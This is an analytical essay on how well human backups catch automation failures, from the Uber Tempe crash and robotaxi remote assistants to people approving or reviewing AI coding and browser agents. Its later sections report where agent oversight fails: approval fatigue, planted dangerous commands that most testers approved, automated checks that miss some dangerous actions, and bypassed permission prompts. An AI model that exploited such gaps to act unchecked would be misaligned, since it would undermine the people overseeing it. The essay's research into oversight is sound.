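The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes it named were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

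The case for holding the operator responsible is strong. Uber had banned phone use and trained her for three weeks, including on hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been looking at the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that only the exact time and place of the crash were unpredictable. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if each run covered the whole 11.2-mile loop. The operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The complacency experiments would suggest that so many uneventful trips gave her little reason to expect the next one to be different.

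Uber could also have discovered the problem from its cabin cameras, which recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The Tempe operator was therefore not an isolated case, though managers usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so we can't tell from these figures how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her video before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

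Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017 so that it could run more cars. The second person had mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, but could also have seen the operator using a phone and objected.

The operator knowingly broke a rule, but Uber could have predicted that some of its 254 operators in Tempe would. Someone designing a backup role should give more weight to Uber's part than to the operator's, because the role has to work with the people who will fill it. An unenforced ban is not a good reason to raise the estimated chance that an operator is looking at the road.

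### What millions of test miles show

Other companies have tested cars for millions of miles with few serious crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 18 collisions or lesser contacts, none causing severe injuries. The company also simulated what would have happened if its operators had not taken over, and found 29 more contacts.

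By this count, the operators averted 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%. The share was probably higher among preventable contacts, since a backup operator can do little about a car that hits theirs from behind. But the calculation relies on Waymo's own simulations of what other road users would have done. It also covers many minor contacts, so it doesn't show how often the operators would have prevented a fatal crash.

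The lack of deaths is weak evidence, because the United States has about one road death per 90 million miles, and even ordinary drivers would most likely have none in 6.1 million. Uber's record also looked reassuring before Tempe. From September 2016 its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In two others, passers-by vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the test car struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

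A low crash count can mean that operators catch nearly every failure or that the cars rarely fail. A company will have one crash if its cars make 100 dangerous errors and its operators catch 99% of them, or if its cars make two and its operators catch half.

There are several possible explanations for the difference between Uber's record and Waymo's:

- **Training** is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included motorised dummies that acted as pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.
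- **Two-person crews** are a plausible safeguard, and the crash came about five months after Uber stopped using them. By late 2019, every company testing in Pennsylvania had two operators in each car. But nobody seems to have randomly assigned crews of one and two, so the size of the benefit is unknown.
- **Frequent interventions** could keep operators involved. Mercedes' test drivers took over far more often than Google's but responded no faster to alerts, though that says little about who was better at noticing failures unaided.
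- **Better automation** leaves less for the operator to catch. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

Better automation and closer supervision seem the most likely main reasons, though the records can't show how much each contributed. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator, installed a camera that alerted inattentive operators and their supervisors, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and drove no faster than 25 mph. Because Uber made these changes at once, even a perfect record afterward would not have shown which one mattered.

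### What disengagement records leave out

California requires companies to report every year how often their test drivers or the cars themselves switch off the automation. The test drivers' response times come from these disengagement reports, which can also show when a company's cars need a lot of help.

Disengagement counts are a poor way to compare companies. The NTSB cites Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk's criticism that a developer can reduce disengagements by letting the car continue in riskier situations. A more cautious developer, whose cars hand over control at the first sign of trouble, would report more disengagements and look worse.

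The bigger problem for judging operators is that the reports leave out failures nobody noticed. If operators take over in 90 dangerous situations and miss 10, the log contains 90 takeovers, the same as if they had faced only 90 and missed none. A simple count also doesn't show whether a takeover came in time. It would include the one in Tempe, where the operator's steering disengaged the automation 0.02 seconds before impact.

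A company could estimate the missing number from its own recordings. It would search all its trips, including uneventful ones, for moments when the car came too close to something or broke a traffic rule. Reviewers who don't know what the operator did would then judge whether a person should have intervened. The operators' success rate is the number of timely interventions divided by the number of situations that needed one. The company should also count harmful interventions, such as the swerve into the parked car.

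### How airline crews monitor

Airline crews are a useful comparison because they are highly trained, work in pairs and spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 ordinary airline flights from a spare cockpit seat for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), a NASA report. They recorded 899 deviations from correct procedure, about 15 per flight, and the crews caught fewer than one in five of them. Of these deviations, 391 were monitoring failures, such as omitting a required callout as the aircraft neared its assigned altitude.

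Most of the departures were harmless, so the crews had less reason to look for them or correct them, and this result doesn't show that pilots would miss four in five autopilot failures. Still, two trained pilots often failed to catch each other's mistakes even with an observer sitting behind them, so adding a second operator may not halve the number of misses.

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested more directly how well pilots supervise automation, with 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the displays of what the automation was doing. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. They were like a driver who sees a stopped car but doesn't realise that the automation won't brake for it.

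Airlines are very safe despite these lapses, partly because the crew of a cruising aircraft usually has minutes to correct a mistake. Aircraft also have independent warning systems, and air traffic controllers watch from the ground. The Tempe operator had only a few seconds, and Uber had switched off the car's independent braking system.

### Robotaxi monitors and remote assistants

Companies still put people in the driver's seat when they begin testing in a new place. WSOC-TV's *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026) reported in July that Waymo planned to follow this testing in Charlotte with driverless operation for its employees, and then with public rides. Once nobody is in the front seat, the human backup usually works in a distant office and has a very different job.

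| Role | How the person learns of a problem | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test specialist at the wheel | Watches the road | Brake or steer at once |
| Safety monitor in a robotaxi's front seat | Watches the road | Stop the car within seconds |
| Tesla remote operator | Often steps in after the car has stopped or got stuck | Drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo remote assistant | Receives a question from the car | Give advice, which the car can reject |
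| Waymo's Event Response Team | Responds to crashes and other incidents | Move a stopped car |

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post in a newsletter critical of the company. The post counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without them up to September, using reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles by then, or roughly 80,000 miles per crash. Without a comparable mileage for the cars with monitors, these counts can't show whether the monitors prevented crashes.

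The service has since grown. NHTSA's October notice *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months of the company's Cybercab service.

Tesla's remote operators have caused some crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes one that Tesla classed as a remote-operator collision in its report to the regulator. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed, so the problem was already apparent, and the operator failed at the last step, controlling the car safely. A remote operator sees the scene only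 through cameras and after a short delay.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants answer specific questions from the cars and don't continuously watch any vehicle. In February, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants do not drive the cars. Only the Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

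These assistants would be of little use in an emergency like the one in Tempe, where the car predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead. The median delay in each direction is about 0.15 seconds for American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, which leaves too little of the 1.2 seconds for someone to read a question, understand an unfamiliar scene and reply. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reports that after the collision the assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

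An assistant can still cause harm by giving a wrong answer. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent an assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No one was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary and come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

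*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, cites this incident as a reason to doubt that the cars will reject dangerous advice. It also raises the question of whether the assistant held an American driving licence. The lack of one seems an unlikely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and the report's concern about foreign licences is about Waymo's overseas staff. The report's most useful finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate.

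The frequency of requests matters more as the services expand. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August, and its cars there kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle. If assistants answer 10,000 safety-critical questions a week and get one in 1,000 wrong, they will give ten wrong answers a week.

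An assistant's accuracy is fairly easy to measure, unlike a safety driver's ability to notice a rare failure. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests, much as airports add fake threats to X-ray images. As with late takeovers, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test questions answered without a mistake. The recordings would need to include hard cases, such as a school bus whose lights are hard to see, and the assistants must not be able to tell them from live requests.

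## Applying the evidence to people who supervise AI software agents

A Waymo remote assistant answers questions from a car that waits for the reply. Many people now do something similar with AI agents. These programs use language models to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or using a web browser.

A person can supervise an agent by approving its steps, watching it work or reviewing the finished result. Approving steps differs from watching a road because the agent stops and the prompt stays on the screen until the person answers. Watching an agent live is closer to a driver's job, but the person can usually pause the agent. A reviewer works at their own pace on a result that no longer changes, and has to judge whether it is right rather than notice that something has happened.

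Few people seem to want to watch an agent work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm tried an agent that uses a browser, and eight wanted to leave it running and come back later. Step-by-step approval is also becoming less common. Since August, Anthropic's coding agent has by default sent actions to an automated check instead of to the user, in new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Reviewing finished work is therefore likely to become a larger part of the supervisor's job.

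### Which findings carry over

| Finding from older research | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People report rare signals less readily | Plausibly | A stricter criterion can affect any yes-or-no decision |
| People check reliable automation less | Plausibly | Supervisors of agents usually have other work, as people in the complacency experiments did |
| People lose situation awareness | Plausibly | The supervisor hasn't worked through the steps that led to the result |
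| Unused skills fade | Possibly | Few studies have measured this in people who use agents |
| Perceptual sensitivity declines | Mostly not | Text on a screen is easy to see but hard to judge |
| Takeover takes a certain number of seconds | Mostly not | The work can usually wait |

The last row has an exception for irreversible actions. An agent can delete a folder faster than a driver can look up from a phone, so supervisors can't rely on reacting in time, and the agent has to stop and ask before it acts.

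People also disagree about what counts as a failure by an agent, a difficulty that drivers mostly don't face. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants in the browser study changed their minds about what they wanted partway through a task. Before counting hits and false alarms, a tester has to decide what the agent should have done.

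### Programmers reviewing an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reviewing. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that they missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

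Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them did check the code, relying on the automatic checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. But many checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, code meant to add up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have shown this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

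The results fit the three links of a backup operator's job quite well. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, understood it in 30 of those, and fixed the defect in 26 of those 30. They fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures therefore came from participants not looking in the right place. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who frequently used agents did no better than those who didn't.

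A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The experiment measures how well people evaluate an agent's work, not how their performance declines over a period of monitoring. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so failures were common. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Dissanayake and colleagues report no false alarm rate, so their results can't show whether people became better at recognising defects or just more suspicious.

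### Checking agents that use a browser

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar problems in three small studies of 12 people each. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

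The researchers then tried different ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

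In the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface. People took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds with the old interface. Overall accuracy was 77%, up from 73%. But judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. An organisation that measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the new interface was clearly better.

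### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show inattention, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that in 1,000 requests, one is dangerous and 29 are unwanted for ordinary reasons, such as editing the wrong file. A perfect reviewer would approve 97.0% of them, and one who missed only the dangerous request would approve 97.1%. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which it takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. But people may reject a plan because they want something else.

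The rate also leaves out prompts that people have switched off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Other evidence suggests that some approvals are careless. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. Even a careful reader can't always judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a command to run a setup script, which looks routine but can execute any code the script contains. Reading that prompt more carefully would not help, but a description of the command's effects might.

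Planting a dangerous request is a much better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is the closest anyone has come to a vigilance experiment with agents, and the result is hard to dismiss. But Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the rest. The published account does not report the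 testers' false alarm rate.

The cause of the decline is uncertain too. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester may be tired or may have learned to expect harmless prompts. A break should reduce tiredness but would do little to change that expectation.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that agents produce more material than people can follow, that repeated approvals wear down attention, and that people who delegate their work lose the skills they need to judge it. Companies may then treat careless approvals as a sign of success and train agents to produce work that is easy to approve, which would weaken supervision further.

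The evidence for these premises varies a great deal:

- **Shortcuts in checking** have direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* behaved similarly.
- **Declining attention** also has some direct support, from users' own accounts and now from Anthropic's planted commands.
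- **Lost situation awareness** rests mainly on analogy with older automation, though some developers do report feeling distant from code they have to review.
- **Lost skill** rests on analogy and self-reports. One cited study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they weren't supervising an agent, and brain connectivity isn't a measure of how many errors someone would catch.
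- **The training loop** is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

The evidence therefore supports the claim better for attention within a session than for lasting loss of ability. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test people's unaided skills before and after months of supervising agents, and compare the change with that in people who kept doing the work themselves.

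Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons not to wait for adaptation, but they don't show that the harm is permanent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a single round of results may have been enough to improve people's checking.

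### Supervising without constant vigilance

The opposing argument is that nobody needs to stay vigilant if software checks every action and people review only samples or important decisions. Anthropic's experiment supports using software to check every action. Its automated check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. The testers blocked only six commands that the check would have allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

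Automated checks also miss dangerous actions. In an earlier test described by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The company warned that the check was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Agents' errors often leave evidence in the log that a later check could find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of these no agent acted on it. An independent check of the log could have caught many of these errors without a person monitoring the run. But an AI model did the analysis. The study also covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such checks would raise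 in successful ones.

Random sampling works for errors that recur. If a person reviews 10% of an agent's actions and recognises half the errors they see, they have a 5% chance of catching any one error. If the agent makes the same error 20 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and after 60 times, it is 95%. The chance of catching an error in a single irreversible action is only 5%.

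People should therefore review irreversible actions before they happen, and can leave most of the rest until later. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* works roughly this way, running three or four sessions at once with automated checks but switching back to individual review when the work touches other teams. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives a reason to keep such reviews few, since every routine request uses attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one.

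Users can also reduce prompts by permanently approving a type of action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that each "always allow" click expands what the agent can do without further approval. This makes it less likely that anyone will review a dangerous action.

Mitchell and colleagues are less opposed to this approach than their main claim suggests. They recommend reviewing related actions in batches, automated checks, breaks, rotation and planted errors. The main disagreement is whether people who review only occasionally will stay skilled enough to do it well, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

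### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

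The EU postponed these requirements in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. EUR-Lex gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

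Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that helps a programmer write a website usually would not.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and awareness of automation bias doesn't ensure that overseers catch failures. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most silent defects. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. A provider could offer better evidence of effective oversight by planting failures and reporting how many its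 overseers catch.

### The missing experiment

No published study has followed people through long periods of real work with an agent that rarely fails. Anthropic's testers encountered one planted command in a single session. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared ways of presenting approval requests, but its 80 participants made only 12 decisions each.

In a better experiment, researchers would observe developers working on their own projects for several weeks. If one prompt in 1,000 were a planted failure, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would see one about every two working weeks. As in Anthropic's study, the researchers would change only what the person sees, so approving a planted failure would do no harm. They should include obvious and subtle failures, and record how often people reject harmless requests.

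The timing of the planted failures could help show whether people miss them because they are tired or because they have learned to trust the agent. If tiredness is the main cause, people should catch more failures early in the day than late, even after weeks of use. If learned trust is the main cause, a night's sleep should make little difference.

The researchers should also randomly assign people to approve every action, approve only irreversible ones, or review finished work after automated checks. If each person provides one result, each group would need about 105 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 17% and 5%.

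## Calculating how much risk a backup operator removes

Whether the backup is a driver, a remote assistant or a programmer approving an agent's commands, an organisation that relies on them needs to know how much harm they prevent. This depends on how often the automation fails as well as on how well the person performs. If a dangerous failure is one that would cause harm unless somebody intervened, then

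remaining harm rate = failure rate × (1 − P)

where P, the share of dangerous failures in which the operator prevents harm, is the product of the three links in the backup's job: noticing, resuming control in time and doing the right thing.

Suppose a car has one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. Its operator notices 70% of them, resumes control in time in 90% of the cases they notice, and responds correctly in 90% of those. The company then makes failures one-tenth as frequent, and the operator, who now almost never sees one, notices only 30%. All these figures are illustrative.

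| | Original automation | Failures ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per million hours | 100 | 10 |
| P | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Harms the operator prevents | 57 | 2.4 |
| Harms that remain | 43 | 7.6 |

The improvement makes the car much safer, but the operator now contributes very little to its safety.

The last two probabilities are conditional on the steps before them so that the assessor doesn't count the same misses more than once. Of all failures, noticed or not, the original car's operator resumes control in time in 63% and acts correctly in 57%. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.63 and 0.57 would give a P of only 0.25.

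Using a figure from the wrong experiment can cause the opposite error, overstating how much risk the operator removes. In the earlier lognormal example, about 98% of drivers take over within 7 seconds of an alert. A driver who gets no alert and notices a stopped car 4 seconds late has 3 of those 7 seconds left, and only 59% of drivers respond that quickly.

### When better automation increases harm

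Better automation could in principle make a car more dangerous by making its operator less attentive. If the failure rate falls from f₁ to f₂ while P falls from P₁ to P₂, total harm rises only if

f₁/f₂ < (1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁)

Harm rises only if the missed share grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In the example, the missed share grows from 43% to 76%, so harm would rise only if the failure rate fell by a factor of less than 1.75. If the operator prevented no harm at all, that limit would be 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Cutting the failure rate by a larger factor than this makes the car safer, however inattentive the operator becomes.

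The limit is much higher when the operator starts out very effective, as can happen with immature automation that fails often enough to keep people alert. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a safety case for road testing has to account for how well supervisors cope with the particular failures they will face. They expect the greatest danger at an intermediate stage, when failures are too rare to keep the supervisor engaged but still common enough to cause many crashes. These illustrative figures show how that could happen:

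| One dangerous failure every | Share the operator prevents | Remaining harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 99.9% | 100 |
| 1,000 hours | 70% | 300 |
| 100,000 hours | 20% | 8 |

Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical, so they show that such a stage is possible but not where it begins or ends. Their practical advice is still sound, that a company should supervise its test drivers more closely as its cars move from immature to moderately mature. Uber instead cut its crews from two people to one a few months before the Tempe crash.

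A backup can become less effective as the automation improves, even without boredom. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned driving system and a separate automatic safety monitor. Training the driving system more could make the monitor less effective, and in some cases it made the driving system safer but the whole car less safe. Training can remove the errors the monitor catches and leave those it misses. The same could happen with human backups if developers fix the most obvious failures first.

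### Figures from human reliability analysis

Many engineers in the nuclear industry still use the estimates of human error that Swain and Guttmann (1980) published in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The handbook gives a 10% chance that someone checking another person's work with a checklist will miss an error, with a plausible range of 5% to 50%. For checking without written materials, the estimate is 20%, with a range of 10% to 90%.

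Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from their experience with weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare, when they inspected passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect. A backup driver's job has all three features, so a 10% miss rate would be a very optimistic assumption.

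The handbook's estimate for emergencies is a 25% chance of error under extreme stress, with a range of 3% to 75%. It rests on two military studies:

- **Bomber crews.** Interviewers asked 153 commanders of B-50 aircraft about emergencies they had survived. About 15% of the critical actions they described had been ineffective. Commanders who died could not take part, and the 15% is a share of the incidents people reported, not of all their opportunities to make a mistake.
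- **Soldiers under apparent shellfire.** Experimenters convinced 24 soldiers that stray artillery shells were landing near them while they tried to repair a radio. Eight panicked and fled.

Swain and Guttmann judged that plant operators would do worse than the commanders and better than the soldiers, and chose a figure between 15% and 33%. They also estimated that operators would have a 90% chance of error five minutes after a major loss of reactor coolant and 10% after thirty minutes. They called the coolant-loss estimates speculative because no such accident had happened.

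If the original car's operator had a 25% chance of doing the wrong thing instead of 10%, P would fall from 0.57 to 0.47. Over the handbook's full range, P would be between 0.16 and 0.61, leaving 39 to 84 harms per million hours.

Other methods start from very different numbers. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), teach a method called SPAR-H with basic error rates of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for acting on it. SPAR-H multiplies both rates by ten when there is barely enough time and treats failure as certain when there is too little. The NRC has acknowledged that the available methods make different assumptions and often give different results, and has since reviewed research to collect data on human error for a newer method.

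Chemical plants use a simpler rule. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets stricter requirements if a company claims that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold. A tenfold reduction corresponds to a P of 0.9, which *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (Logerot, 2022) describes as a common assumption. But an alarm may be faulty or switched off, and the operator may not know how to respond.

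*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists conditions for claiming any risk reduction from an operator, including written steps, enough time to respond and evidence that operators can respond in that time. A driver who has to notice a failure without an alarm meets few of these conditions. The operator in the example reduces risk by a factor of 2.3 at first and only 1.3 after the automation improves.

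### Harms and dependencies outside the formula

Needless interventions can cause harm too, so the full calculation is

remaining harm rate = failure rate × (1 − P) + needless interventions per hour × chance that each causes harm

Suppose the operator of the improved car intervenes needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one in 400 of these interventions causes a crash. These crashes add 2.5 harms per million hours, slightly more than the 2.4 the operator prevents.

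Designers may also leave out safeguards because they expect the operator to step in. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* describes safety arguments for driver-assistance systems based on the assumption that the driver will correct any malfunction in time. A fair calculation compares the car with the one the company would have built without relying on an operator. Suppose the original car causes 100 harms, and the company would have fitted automatic braking that prevents 60 of them. If it relies instead on an operator who prevents 57, the car causes 43 harms rather than 40.

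Averages can mislead when failures are most common at times of poor attention. Suppose an operator notices 90% of failures on busy roads and 50% on long, quiet ones, and spends half the time on each. The average over time is 70%, but if four in five failures happen on the quiet roads, the operator notices only 58% of them. The assessor should calculate P separately for each kind of road and failure, then add up the remaining harms.

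Swain and Guttmann's method allows for two operators' tendency to miss the same failures with a degree of dependence, a. If each person misses a share k of failures, then

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = a + (1 − a) × k

The method has five values for a: 0%, 5%, about 14%, 50% and 100%. If two operators each fail to prevent 43% of harms, the pair fails in 19% of cases when the operators are independent, 31% when a is 50%, and 43% when a is 100%.

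*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that engineers have used these values for over four decades without a documented basis. Yang and Park estimated *a* for eight pairs of consecutive actions from the errors of student operators in a nuclear plant simulator, and the results ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate depended on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the actions were steps in a procedure, so the results are a poor guide to two people watching a road.

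Each operator may also rely on the other. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector had to check the force an assembler applied with a wrench. The inspector asked the assembler what the reading should be. The assembler then watched the inspector instead of the meter and stopped when the inspector said the reading was right. An analyst who assumed that the inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

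Experiments show that this kind of reliance is common but avoidable. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored automation with a partner checked it less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. Pairs whose members expected individual feedback kept checking and did better than people working alone.

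In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people inspected images one after the other, and pairs found more targets than individuals, even when the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks and spent less time searching. The 2018 experiment is a closer comparison for a test car, because the two people in the car watch at the same time. A company with two-person crews should therefore score each person separately.

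### Comparing the operator with other safeguards

Whether an operator is worth having depends on what else the company could do for the same money.

| Safeguard | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | The danger is an obstacle its sensors can recognise | Needless braking endangers traffic behind |
| Safe stop | The automation can detect that it is failing | Other vehicles may hit the stopped car |
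| Second independent system | The two systems fail in different situations | Shared sensors or training data can make both fail together |
| Narrower operating area | Most failures happen in a few known conditions | The car can make fewer trips |

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for comparing automatic monitors. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves safety, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is how much useful service the monitor prevents. These measures also suit human monitors.

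*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such measures to software that helps aircraft land using camera images. Two monitors, one for operating conditions and one for unfamiliar images, together reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, about 37%. The availability cost was 0.275, partly because the monitor for unfamiliar images can reject images the software would have handled correctly. Assessors should therefore account for needless interventions by technical safeguards as well as by people.

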